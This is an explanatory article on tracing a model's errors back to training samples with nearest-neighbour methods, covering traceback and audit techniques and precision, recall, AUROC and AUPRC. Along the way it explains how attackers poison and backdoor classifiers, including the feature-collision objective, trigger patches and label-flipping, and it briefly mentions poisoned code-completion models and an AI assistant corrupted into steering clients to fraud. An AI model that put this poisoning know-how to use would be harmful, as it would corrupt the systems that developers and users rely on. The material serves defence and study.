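# Tracing a Model's Behaviour to Its Training Samples with Nearest-Neighbour Methods, and How Accurate the Tracing Is

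## What does it mean to trace a model's behaviour to its training samples?

Training data attribution is the task of estimating which training samples are responsible for a given output of a machine-learning model. People use it to look for the cause in the data when a model does something wrong, harmful or odd. Nearest-neighbour methods do this by comparison. A neural network converts the input or output in question into a list of numbers and does the same for every training sample, and the samples with the closest lists become the candidate causes. These methods can select samples that resemble the output but didn't cause it, and miss samples that caused it but don't resemble it.

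*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) describes an image classifier that labelled a photograph of a sheep "dog". Bacha and George scored each training picture by how much another round of training on it would worsen the answer, and two pictures stood out. One showed a dalmatian, which looks rather like the sheep. The other contained both a dog and a sheep, and a map of the influential pixels highlighted the dog. Whether those two pictures are to blame for the error depends on how we define and measure blame.

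### Pictures as points in space

An image classifier learns from a training set of pictures, each with a label such as "sheep" or "dog". During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the classifier's parameters, the millions of numbers inside it, until its answers mostly match the labels. Only the parameters remain afterwards, and they hold no record of which picture changed which number. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Poison Forensics* that every training sample may have contributed to the final result.

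The network works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last layer takes the list from the layer before it, the penultimate layer, and computes a score for each class. Let φ(x) be the penultimate layer's list for picture x, and let w be the list of weights for one class. The score for that class is the dot product w · φ(x), which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The network's answer is the class with the highest score.

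The list φ(x) is the picture's feature vector, and the part of the network that produces it is called an encoder. In ResNet-18, a small and widely used image network, the vector has 512 entries. Two photographs of sheep on different hillsides may have hardly a pixel in common and still have similar feature vectors, because the last layer has to give both the same label. This makes it appealing to compare pictures in this feature space rather than pixel by pixel.

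There are two common ways to compare. Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance, extended to many dimensions:

distance(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …)

Cosine similarity looks only at the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. It equals 1 when both vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The two measures can disagree about which neighbour is nearest. Starting from (3, 4), the point (4, 3) is only 1.4 away while (6, 8) is 5 away, so Euclidean distance favours (4, 3). But (6, 8) points in exactly the same direction as (3, 4), with a cosine of 1 against 0.96, so cosine similarity favours (6, 8).

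### Three meanings of "responsible"

Someone who asks which training samples are responsible for an output may be asking about the data's history, specifically whether somebody planted a sample to make the model misbehave. That depends on who put the sample there and why, which may not be evident from the sample itself. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

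Or the question may be counterfactual: would the model behave differently if the developer had left the sample out? Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, write the influence of training sample k on the query q (the input or output whose cause is in question) as

I(q, k) = E[B(q; θₖ) − B(q; θ)]

Here θ stands for the parameters of the actual model, θₖ for those of the model after some change to sample k, B for a number that measures the behaviour of interest, and E for an average over the randomness of training. The formula does not specify which change to make to the sample or how to measure the behaviour, and both choices can affect the result. Li and colleagues ranked training samples by influence in a model of clothing pictures simple enough for them to compute the effects exactly. Deleting samples gave a different ranking from giving them extra weight.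 The ranking changed again when they measured the behaviour by the raw class score instead of the loss, the usual penalty for a wrong answer. Because the calculations were exact, these differences came from the choice of change and measure, not from approximation.

The remaining meaning is resemblance. The sample's feature vector lies close to the query's, and that is all.

Nearest-neighbour methods measure resemblance. Investigators use it as evidence that somebody planted a sample or that removing the sample would change the model's behaviour, and the inference may be good or bad. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is unusually clear about this limit. It describes a system that can list the training texts most similar to an output, as measured by the model's own encoder, and the accompanying note begins "Similarity not causation".

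A similarity score still has a limited causal interpretation. Li and colleagues show that the dot product of two feature vectors equals, up to a constant, the change in the query's score after one artificial training step that adds the training sample's vector to the last layer's weights. Nobody runs this step in practice, and it doesn't depend on the sample's label. So a picture of a dog labelled "dog" and the same picture labelled "sheep" would get identical similarity scores, although training on them pushes the classifier in opposite directions.

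A toy problem from Bacha and George makes the gap between resemblance and cause easy to check by hand. A model with two weights has to learn the rule y = x₁ + x₂. Every training point except one lies on the horizontal axis and so carries information about x₁ only. The exception sits at (0, c), and whatever the model learns about x₂ comes from there. For a query at (0, t) the prediction is

t · c² / (c² + λ)

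where λ is a constant that keeps the weights small. Now put in some numbers: t = 1, c = 10, λ = 1, with the nearest of the horizontal points at (1, 0). The prediction is 0.99, close to the correct answer of 1. The query's nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance is (1, 0), only 1.4 away, and deleting it changes the prediction not at all. The point at (0, 10) is 9 away, and deleting it sends the prediction to zero. Cosine similarity happens to pick the right culprit in this case.

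The historical and counterfactual meanings can also lead to different conclusions. Shan and colleagues describe poisoning as a group effect. An attack usually needs a critical mass of planted samples, and each one's contribution is small and hard to quantify. Deleting a single planted sample may therefore leave the misbehaviour unchanged, even though that sample is responsible for it in the historical sense.

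### What attackers plant

A poisoned sample is a training sample that somebody has altered or mislabelled to make the model misbehave. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether the attacker changes only the labels, only the inputs, or both.

The simplest kind is a wrong label on an unaltered picture, and a person who looks at both can in principle spot the error.

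Most backdoor attacks change both the pictures and their labels. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training pictures and gives them a label of the attacker's choice. The trained model then behaves normally unless the trigger is present. In the standard example, a backdoored classifier classifies a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

Clean-label poisons are harder to spot because their labels look correct to a person. They come in two broad designs. In one, the poison imitates the target's features. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an aeroplane that an attacker wants the model to call a frog. The poisons look like frogs and are labelled "frog", but they surround the aeroplane in feature space, so the model's boundary between the two classes shifts to include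 the aeroplane with the frogs. These poisons are close to the query almost by definition, at least in the feature space the attacker designed them for. In the other design, training on the poison moves the model's parameters in much the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label would. These poisons need not lie near the target in feature space, so a nearest-neighbour search is less likely to find them. Some backdoors are also clean-label, so backdoor and clean-label attacks overlap.

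Documented attacks outside the laboratory have been cruder than any of this. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day. NIST lists this attack along with attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from new inputs after release.

### Tracebacks, audits and tests of dataset use

A traceback starts from one observed misbehaviour and looks for the poisoned samples that caused it. Shan and colleagues, who framed the problem and built a system for it, assume that the investigator has the model, the training set, the input and the wrong answer it produced. If several attackers have poisoned the same model independently, the traceback should find only the samples behind that misbehaviour. An audit searches the whole training set for anything suspicious, usually before training, without a specific misbehaviour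 to start from.

The practical difference for a nearest-neighbour method is that a traceback measures distance from a query, while an audit has no query and needs another reference point. Peri and colleagues compare each training sample with its neighbours in the training set and discard it if its label differs from the most common label among them. *SAGE* (2026) instead judges each sample by its cosine similarity to a set of verified examples.

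Audits come early enough to prevent harm, but they look for a vulnerability that nobody has yet activated, and they miss an attacker who breaks into the server between the audit and training. A traceback has much better evidence but comes after the damage. It also assumes there was an attack, and many errors have no culprit. Nobody planted the dalmatian, for example. Because a traceback can end in an accusation against a person or a supplier, Shan and colleagues put a very high value on precision (the share of flagged samples that are truly responsible), though they also want high recall (the share of responsible samples that get flagged).

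*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) traces insecure code completions to poisoned training files, using similarity only to narrow the search. The method starts from a user's report of one insecure completion. An encoder compares the reported snippet with each function in each file and keeps the closest files, on the assumption that the poisoned ones contain the same unsafe logic under different variable names. A language model then reads the shortlisted files and decides which ones contain that logic. In most of the tests, 20 poisoned files are hidden among 80,000 clean ones.

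Tracebacks and audits both identify individual samples. Other methods test whether a developer used a given dataset at all, which the literature confusingly also calls "data tracing". The best-known example is *Radioactive Data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020). The owner of a picture collection alters the pictures imperceptibly before release, so that the feature vectors of each class shift slightly in a secret random direction. If someone trains a classifier on them, its weights for that class tend to shift in the same direction. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a fixed vector and a random direction averages 0 with variance 1/d. When d is in the hundreds, a clearly positive similarity between the weights and the secret direction is therefore unlikely to arise by chance, and the owner can calculate exactly how unlikely. With marks on 1% of ImageNet, a benchmark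 of more than a million labelled photographs, the test on a ResNet-18 gave a probability of about one in ten thousand that chance alone would produce the result. The marks lowered the model's accuracy by roughly 0.1%.

The test yields one probability for the whole collection, so it cannot identify which picture led to a particular error. It also works only for owners who marked their data in advance. According to *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), a later evaluation by Atli and colleagues found the test strong when the tester sees only the model's outputs, but weaker when the tester has full access to the model and there are few classes or few samples per class. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) applies the idea to text. Owners publish a reworded version of their dataset with a hidden statistical mark, then test whether a suspect language model's outputs show traces of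 that mark.

### Who wants a trace

Developers want a trace so that they can repair something. In another experiment, Bacha and George put a red square in the corner of the sheep pictures in a training set of sheep and cows. The classifier came to rely on the square and often misclassified sheep without it as cows. A heat map of a misclassified photograph highlighted the sheep, which didn't help because the problem was the missing square. The most influential training pictures were sheep with red squares, which made it clear what to fix. After an attack, the repair may also involve dropping an unreliable data vendor or securing a breached server. Identifying the vendor or server takes records of where each sample came from, as well as the trace.

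Others want to hold someone to account. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause could be a poisoned fine-tuning set, a corrupted document store or a malicious prompt. The model's provider holds the training data and can check it. The firm has its logs and prompts, and an outside regulator has only the model's inputs and outputs, so neither can search the training set for neighbours. Responsibility may also lie with something other than a sample. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, assign it to whole stages of development by estimating how the model would behave if a given round of training had never happened.

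Tracing also matters to the people who made the data. Artists and publishers have sued AI companies over training on their work, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, note that EU law now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, argue that no single kind of attribution can serve everybody. A blanket licence can pay creators without fine-grained tracing, but a writer who hopes to build a reputation needs credit by name. Users who want to avoid plagiarism need to know what a text resembles, whether or not the similar work influenced it. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) raises the possibility of royalties for each use of a model, which would require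 estimating influence. Contributors would have trouble checking the calculations because, as *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) observes, data providers who seek compensation typically have no direct access to the model.

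## How does a nearest-neighbour trace work?

Anyone who holds the training set and a suitable encoder can run a nearest-neighbour trace in a few lines of code. Take the aeroplane that a poisoned model calls a frog. The investigator puts every training picture through the encoder, puts the aeroplane through it as well, and sorts the training pictures labelled "frog" by how close their feature vectors lie to the aeroplane's. The pictures at the top of the list are the suspects. Write q for the query, ŷ for the label the model gave it, and xᵢ and yᵢ for the i-th training sample and its label. The trace then returns

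the k samples with yᵢ = ŷ and the smallest ‖φ(xᵢ) − φ(q)‖

Almost everything in that line is a choice, starting with the encoder φ.

### From the query to a list of suspects

The encoder can be the misbehaving model itself, cut off after its penultimate layer, or a separate network trained on other data. The model computes its answer from its own features, so if it confuses an aeroplane with frogs, the aeroplane's features should be close to those of frogs. But it learned those features from the poisoned data. A separate encoder avoids that problem but contains no information about the model, so once the investigator has fixed the class to search, it gives the same ranking for every model trained on the same pictures. The two kinds of encoder can produce very different lists.

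Next, every training sample goes through the encoder once. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, do this for CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes of 5,000. They switch off the random distortions that training usually applies, so that each picture has one fixed vector, and then rescale every vector to length 1. For vectors of length 1,

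‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity always produce the same ranking. With the smaller of the two public, ready-made encoders they use, the result is a table of 50,000 rows and 384 columns. An investigator can keep this table and reuse it, and each new query then costs one pass through the encoder and 50,000 comparisons. On far larger datasets, investigators often settle for an approximate search.

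The query has to be the exact input the model received. When tracing a backdoor, that includes the trigger. If the trigger is a yellow sticker on a stop sign and the query image lacks the sticker, its nearest neighbours will be ordinary stop signs rather than the poisoned samples.

The investigator then searches the training samples labelled with the wrong class the model gave, because the poisons normally carry that label. A backdoor attacker relabels pictures to the target class, and a clean-label attacker starts from pictures that already belong to it. If the investigator searched every class, the nearest neighbours of an aeroplane misclassified as a frog would mostly be correctly labelled aeroplanes, which didn't teach the model to answer "frog". *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images* (Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2023) also restricts the search to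 one class, and reports that this restriction is "critical". It traces ordinary predictions, where the class of interest is the picture's true class, so for a picture of an aeroplane it ranks only the aeroplanes in the training set.

Some attacks break this pattern. FLIP, an attack that Dey and Islam study, changes 1,500 of the labels in CIFAR-10 without changing any images. One version makes the model classify trucks that carry a trigger as deer. The attack chooses the new labels by optimisation, and only 1,209 of them are "deer". A search restricted to samples labelled "deer" can't find the other 291, however good the encoder is. In the dog-to-cat version, all but one of the 1,500 new labels are "cat", so restricting the search to that label excludes only one changed sample.

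The investigator then ranks the candidates. If the vectors haven't been rescaled to length 1, the plain dot product is a risky measure because it tends to give long vectors higher scores. For the query (3, 4), an exact copy scores 25, but (30, 0) scores 90, although it points in a rather different direction (the cosine is 0.6). Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, checked how often the top-ranked training sample belonged to the class that the model had predicted for the query. With penultimate-layer features, averaged over several datasets, this happened 89% of the time for cosine similarity, 88% for Euclidean distance and 58% for the dot product. They attributed the failures of dot-product measures to a few samples with unusually long vectors, which can rank first for any query. Singla and colleagues instead use a measure based on a small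 classifier that separates the query from the rest of its class.

The last step is to cut the ranked list, keeping only the top k samples. Suppose an attacker planted 50 poisons and the ranking puts all 50 at the top. Cutting at k = 25 gives 100% precision and 50% recall, while cutting at k = 200 gives 25% precision and 100% recall. Only k = 50 gives 100% for both, and the investigator doesn't know how many poisons there are. Dey and Islam cut at the true number of poisons to compare their results with earlier work, but they never treat this as something a defender could do.

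A trace with a fixed k always returns k training samples as suspects, even if nobody poisoned the data. A trace with a distance threshold can return none, which is the right result when poisoning didn't cause the error. However, the same distance can be small in one part of the feature space and large in another, so some methods adjust for how crowded the neighbourhood is.

The same difficulty arises whenever scores from different classes share one cut-off. SPECTRE, an older detector that Dey and Islam reimplemented, fits a separate statistical model to each class and scores samples by how badly they fit. In the dog-to-cat attack, they had it delete the 2,728 highest-scoring samples overall. Of these, 2,372 lay outside the class that held 1,499 of the 1,500 poisons, and recall was 23%. When they used the same scores to delete 2,728 samples from that class alone, recall rose to 81%. A traceback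 has an advantage here because the investigator can see from the wrong answer which class to search, while an audit has to spread its deletions over all classes.

### Deep k-NN: comparing a sample with its neighbours

Deep k-NN, the audit rule of Peri and colleagues, discards a training sample if its label differs from the most common label among its neighbours. The neighbours are the k training samples nearest to it by Euclidean distance between penultimate-layer vectors. The rule keeps a sample whose label is tied for most common.

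It helps to see how an attacker makes the poisons that this rule targets. In the feature collision attack, the attacker starts from a picture b of a frog and looks for a picture x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where t is the aeroplane and β is a constant. Minimising the distance in feature space pulls the poison towards the aeroplane, while the β term keeps it looking like the original frog. A trace that starts from the aeroplane sorts training samples by exactly the distance that the attacker has minimised, provided the investigator's encoder resembles the attacker's. Deep k-NN exploits a side effect. The poison carries the label "frog" and now sits among aeroplanes, so its neighbours outvote it.

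The aeroplanes around a poison outvote its "frog" label only if k is large enough. Suppose there are five poisons close together, so that each has four others with the same label nearby. With k = 3, all three voters may be poisons, and the sample stays in the training set. With k = 11, at most four votes come from poisons and at least seven from other samples, nearly all of them aeroplanes. Peri and colleagues therefore want k to be more than twice the number of poisons. This stops the poisons from forming a majority, but "frog" could still be the most common label if the remaining votes were split among several classes. In practice, the researchers found that a neighbourhood usually contains only two classes.

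If k is too large, the rule starts to discard clean samples. With 50 pictures in each class and k well above 100, the neighbourhood of an ordinary aeroplane may include every aeroplane and every frog. If the picture isn't counted as its own neighbour, at most 49 of its neighbours are aeroplanes and 50 are frogs, so the rule discards it. In tests with classes of this size and five poisons, Peri and colleagues found that protection began to level off at k = 10, and that the accuracy of the retrained model dropped sharply once k exceeded four times the class size. They recommend a k between one and two times the class size, which a defender can choose without knowing how many poisons there are.

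On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, that means at least 5,000 neighbours vote. *SAGE* also sets k to the class size when it tests Deep k-NN as a rival method. With k that large, the rule is closer to checking which class's cloud of points the sample sits in, and the sample's immediate surroundings matter little.

The parameter k therefore means different things in the two procedures. In a trace, k is the number of training samples listed as suspects, and it should be close to the number of poisons. In Deep k-NN, k is the number of neighbours that vote, which should be far larger than the number of poisons, and the votes determine how many samples are listed.

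Even with a sensible k, a small class may have too few members to outvote the poisoned samples among them. In tests by Peri and colleagues, more attacks succeeded when the class under attack was less than about 0.7 times the size of the others. Duplicating that class's images until all classes were the same size almost completely fixed this.

The audit's rule does not depend on a particular error, so it returns the same samples whichever misclassification is under investigation. It also treats accidental labelling mistakes the same way as poisoned samples. The audit also needs more computation: on CIFAR-10, it compares every pair of samples, about 1.25 billion in total, while a trace computes at most 50,000 distances.

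The audit and the trace can also miss different kinds of poison. For example, a few thousand backdoored pictures with the trigger and the attacker's label might form a tight cluster in feature space. If they outnumber other pictures among each one's nearest neighbours, their labels match the majority and the Deep k-NN audit keeps them all. A query with the trigger may land in the middle of that cluster, in which case the trace finds them. A mislabelled picture far from the query stands out in the audit but never appears in the trace.

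Deep k-NN needs most of the labels in a neighbourhood to be right, but not all of them. *SAGE* argues that because the method relies on labels, it suits clean-label attacks but offers no advantage once attackers manipulate the labels themselves. That seems too strong. Dey and Islam found that a version of Deep k-NN detects FLIP's changed labels well if the features come from an encoder trained without those labels.

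One version of the trace replaces the yes-or-no vote with a score, the share of a sample's k nearest neighbours whose label differs from its own. The scores can be used to rank samples, but the ranking is coarse because k = 20 gives only 21 possible scores. In the truck-to-deer attack, 396 samples had the maximum score of 1, which means all their neighbours had a different label from theirs. A defender who wants to delete only 100 samples has to pick them from these 396 by some unrelated criterion, which in this case was their order in the file.

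A weighted vote avoids most such ties. *SAGE* compares each training sample x with a small set of examples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned, and computes

poison score = Σⱼ exp(τ cⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ cⱼ)

Here cⱼ is the cosine similarity between x and the j-th verified example, and gⱼ is 1 if that example is a poison and 0 if it is clean. *SAGE* removes samples that score 0.5 or more. Instead of k, it uses a constant τ, which controls how quickly an example's vote shrinks as similarity falls. With τ = 1, an example at a cosine of 0.9 counts about 1.5 times as much as one at 0.5. With τ = 10, it counts about 55 times as much. The best τ depends on how many examples are voting, since many distant examples can together outweigh a close one. *SAGE* learns τ with 200 reference examples but applies it with 22 by default, and acknowledges that this mismatch could matter.

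### Why a close neighbour might be a cause

A training sample's closeness to the query is mathematically linked to its responsibility for the model's output. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) proved in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that, under certain conditions, a classifier's score is a sum with one term for each training sample, and that each term contains the similarity between that sample and the query.

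The proof is short. Suppose training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ‖W‖²

where n is the number of training samples, Lᵢ is the loss on sample i, W contains the last layer's weights for all the classes, and λ is a positive constant that penalises large weights. Let w be the part of W that belongs to the class "frog", so that the frog score of sample i is sᵢ = w · φ(xᵢ). Suppose also that training has reached a stationary point, where the derivative of the whole expression is zero. For w this means

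(1/n) Σᵢ ∂Lᵢ/∂w + 2λw = 0

Changing w affects the loss on sample i only by changing sᵢ, so the chain rule gives ∂Lᵢ/∂w = (∂Lᵢ/∂sᵢ) φ(xᵢ). Putting this in and solving for w gives

w = Σᵢ αᵢ φ(xᵢ), with αᵢ = −(1/(2λn)) ∂Lᵢ/∂sᵢ

In other words, the last layer's weights for "frog" are a weighted sum of the training samples' feature vectors. Taking the dot product of both sides with φ(x) gives the frog score of any picture x:

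w · φ(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ φ(xᵢ) · φ(x)

Each training sample contributes its weight αᵢ times the dot product of its features with those of x. Yeh and colleagues call this contribution the sample's representer value. It can be large only if the weight and the similarity are both reasonably large.

With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, the weight αᵢ depends on pᵢ, the probability of "frog" that the trained model gives for sample i. If the sample's label is "frog", then αᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)/(2λn). Otherwise αᵢ = −pᵢ/(2λn). The samples that the model fits worst therefore get the largest weights in magnitude. For example, a sample labelled "frog" gets a weight proportional to 0.01 if pᵢ is 99%, but 0.6, sixty times as much, if pᵢ is 40%.

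The theorem requires a linear last layer, which nearly all classifiers have, and a penalty on that layer's weights. It also requires a stationary point, which ordinary training generally doesn't reach, so Yeh and colleagues train the last layer a little further with a more precise method. If a finished model was trained without the penalty, they fit a new last layer that reproduces the old model's outputs as closely as possible, so the sum describes a close copy of the original model. On CIFAR-10, the outputs rebuilt from the sum had a correlation of almost 1 with the model's actual outputs, and the procedure took less than a minute.

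The formula divides up a score after training has finished. It doesn't predict what would happen if the developer removed a sample and trained again, because the other samples' weights and the encoder's features would also change. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, lists as a drawback that the method depends only on the final layer's representation. The sum doesn't count any damage a poisoned sample did by altering how earlier layers process pictures.

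### What distance leaves out

Suppose the query has the feature vector (1, 0), and two training samples carry the label the model gave it.

| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature vector | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Distance to the query | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| Dot product with the query | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Weight α | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Contribution to the score | 0.09 | 0.30 |

A is much nearer than B and has a higher cosine similarity and dot product, so a nearest-neighbour trace would rank it first. But B contributes more than three times as much to the score because its weight is five times as large.

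The trace would rank samples in the same order as the representer formula if all the candidates had the same positive weight and feature vectors of the same length. The sign of the weights is another reason to search only the class that the model predicted. Within that class, every weight is zero or positive, so a close neighbour can't have lowered the score. Across classes, the sign varies and can't be determined from distance. When Yeh and colleagues plotted Euclidean distance against representer values for one CIFAR-10 picture, the representer values separated training pictures of the same class from the rest, but distance did not.

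Computing the weights is cheap for someone who has the model. On CIFAR-10, Yeh and colleagues needed about 7 seconds of extra training and then 0.1 seconds per query, against 267 seconds per query for influence functions, the best-known kind of gradient-based attribution. Gradient-based methods also recover part of what distance omits. Hanawa and colleagues show this for a classifier with a single linear layer, where the cosine similarity between two samples' loss gradients equals

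cos(x, x′) · cos(r, r′)

Here r is the sample's residual, the list of probabilities the model gives minus the correct list. The cosine between two samples' residuals is never negative when the samples have the same label, but it can be negative when their labels differ. So the gradient comparison is a similarity comparison with a correction for the labels.

Negative weights matter most for errors that nobody introduced deliberately. Yeh and colleagues examined a classifier of animal photographs that misclassified 15 of 181 test pictures of antelopes, 12 of those 15 as deer. For all 12, the same four training pictures were among those that most reduced the antelope score. Each showed an antelope with another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, but was labelled as the other animal. Training on them had made the model lower the antelope score when a small antelope appeared beside something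 larger. A trace that searched only the pictures labelled "deer" would have missed all four.

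## How is the accuracy of a trace measured?

Researchers have no ready-made list of the responsible samples to check a trace against. They can plant poisoned samples, record them, and count how many the trace finds. Or they can change the training set based on the trace, retrain the model, and see whether its answer changes. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Tests built around one task, such as finding wrong labels, take fairly little compute but evaluate a method only partially, while tests that involve retraining are more principled but take too much compute for routine tuning.

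People also judge a trace by eye, checking whether the top-ranked pictures seem plausible. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) warn in *TRAK* that this is often subjective and unreliable. The check is especially weak for nearest-neighbour methods, because they pick look-alikes by design and so nearly always produce something plausible.

### Counting planted samples

Suppose experimenters plant 500 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000. A trace flags 800 images, and 450 of them are poisons.

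| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Innocent | 350 | 49,150 | 49,500 |
| Total | 800 | 49,200 | 50,000 |

Precision is 450/800, or 56%, and recall is 450/500, or 90%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.69

The false positive rate is the share of innocent images that the trace flags, which is 350/49,500, or 0.7%.

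The 350 wrongly flagged images are 0.7% of all clean images, which is the false positive rate, but 44% of the 800 flagged images, which leaves a precision of 56%. The gap between the 0.7% and the 44% widens as poison becomes a smaller share of the data. Someone who has to act on the flagged images will care about the precision. Plain accuracy, the share of all images that the trace classifies correctly, is even less informative than the false positive rate. It is 99.2% here, but a trace that flagged nothing would score 99.0%.

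F1 weights precision and recall equally. A trace with 90% precision and 56% recall would also score 0.69, although it is much safer to use if the result may lead to an accusation. Under F0.5, a variant that gives precision more weight, the trace in the table scores 0.61 and this one scores 0.80.

When a dataset contains no poison, recall is undefined and precision is zero as soon as the method flags anything, so the false positive rate is the only useful figure. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports a test on the 50,000 clean training images of CIFAR-10. The detector flagged nothing in three of five runs, but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images in the other two, about 3% of the dataset each time. The runs differed only in the random seed used for training. A method that looks accurate in experiments with planted poison may still raise more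 than a thousand false alarms on a clean dataset.

### Scoring the whole ranking

The figures above depend on where the list stops. Other measures score the ranking itself.

Recall at k is the share of the responsible samples that appear among the first k. With 500 poisons, recall at 100 is at most 20%, even if the first 100 samples are all poisons. Experiments that set k to the true number of poisons can report a single score, because precision, recall and F1 are then equal, but no investigator would know how many poisons there are.

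Mean reciprocal rank is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by the rank of the first responsible sample. If the first responsible samples for three queries have ranks 1, 2 and 10, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53. This measure is suitable when one source is enough, such as when finding where a language model could have learned a fact. It is a poor measure for cleaning up after an attack, because a trace that ranks one of 500 poisoned samples first and the other 499 last gets a perfect score.

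AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen poison ranks above a randomly chosen innocent sample. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. A high AUROC can be misleading. Suppose a ranking starts with 2,475 innocent images, 5% of all the innocent ones, and then lists all 500 poisons. Every poison outranks 95% of the innocent images, so the AUROC is 0.95, but an investigator working down the list would have to check 2,475 innocent images before reaching the first poison.

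The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, is much more sensitive to this problem. To compute it, one moves the cut down the list, plots precision against recall at each point, and takes the area under the curve. This is roughly the average of the precision at the rank of each poison. The ranking just described has an AUPRC of 0.09, which is still better than guessing. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that a random ranking scores the share of positives in the data, which is 0.01 here. An AUPRC therefore means little unless one also knows what share of the data was poison.

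Gaps of this kind occur in practice. In the dog-to-cat attack that Dey and Islam studied, one neighbour check had an AUROC of 0.967 but an AUPRC of only 0.348. They also tried ranking samples by the trained model's loss, on the theory that a model fits wrong labels badly. In the truck-to-deer attack, this gave a fairly high AUROC of 0.893, but catching 90% of the 1,500 poisons meant deleting 14,382 clean images as well, so more than nine in ten of the deleted images were clean.

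It is tempting to conclude that AUPRC is simply the better measure when positives are rare, and many papers do. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity is the wrong reason. They show that

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) E[FPR(t) / F(t)]

Here t is the score of a randomly chosen poison, FPR(t) is the false positive rate with the cut at t, F(t) is the share of all samples that score higher than t, and π is the share of poison in the data. The important difference is the division by F(t), which is tiny near the top of the list, so a false positive there is penalised far more than one further down.

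If one of 1,000 ranked samples is a poison, moving it from rank 2 to rank 1 raises the AUROC by 0.001 and the AUPRC from 0.5 to 1. Moving it from rank 501 to rank 500 also raises the AUROC by 0.001, but it raises the AUPRC by only 0.000004. The choice between the measures therefore depends on where in the ranking mistakes do the most harm. AUPRC fits a traceback better, because the investigator starts reading or deleting at the top, so mistakes there matter most. It is less suitable for an auditor who must find every poison, because the poisons near the bottom matter most and moving them barely changes the AUPRC.

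McDermott and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, AUPRC favours improvements in whichever group has more positives. In an audit of a dataset with one heavily poisoned class and one lightly poisoned class, it could reward a detector mainly for finding poisoned samples in the heavily poisoned class. Neither area under the curve reliably predicts how safe the model will be after the developer removes the flagged samples and retrains it.

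### Planted samples that did nothing

So far, every planted sample has counted as responsible. This answers the historical question of who put the sample there, but not the counterfactual question of whether the model would behave differently without it. The answers can differ because attacks sometimes fail. When Dey and Islam changed 1,500 labels to plant a backdoor triggered by a small patch in one corner, it worked on only 32.4% of the attacked images, while the published version, with patches in all four corners, had worked on 99.9%. A trace that found all 1,500 changed labels would have perfect recall whether or not the backdoor worked.

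Even when an attack succeeds, some of the errors would have happened anyway. Dey and Islam trained a model on entirely clean labels, and it still classified 6.1% of the dog pictures containing the trigger as cats. The poisons may be irrelevant for such a query, so a trace that returned none of them might be right.

### Changing the data and retraining

The most direct counterfactual test is to delete one training sample, retrain the model and compare it with the original. Testing every sample in CIFAR-10 this way would take 50,000 retrainings, and random variation between training runs can easily hide the effect of one picture. Researchers therefore usually change many samples at once.

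*Datamodels* (2022) introduced one way of doing this, based on what Singla and colleagues call removal support.

 

Removal support is the smallest set of training samples whose removal makes the model misclassify the query on average across training runs. The definition uses an average because two runs on the same data can give different answers. Mislabel support is the smallest set whose relabelling has the same effect. The new label is normally the wrong class to which the model already assigns the highest probability for the query. Mislabel support tends to be smaller than removal support because a wrong label trains the model towards the error, while a deletion only removes evidence for the right answer.

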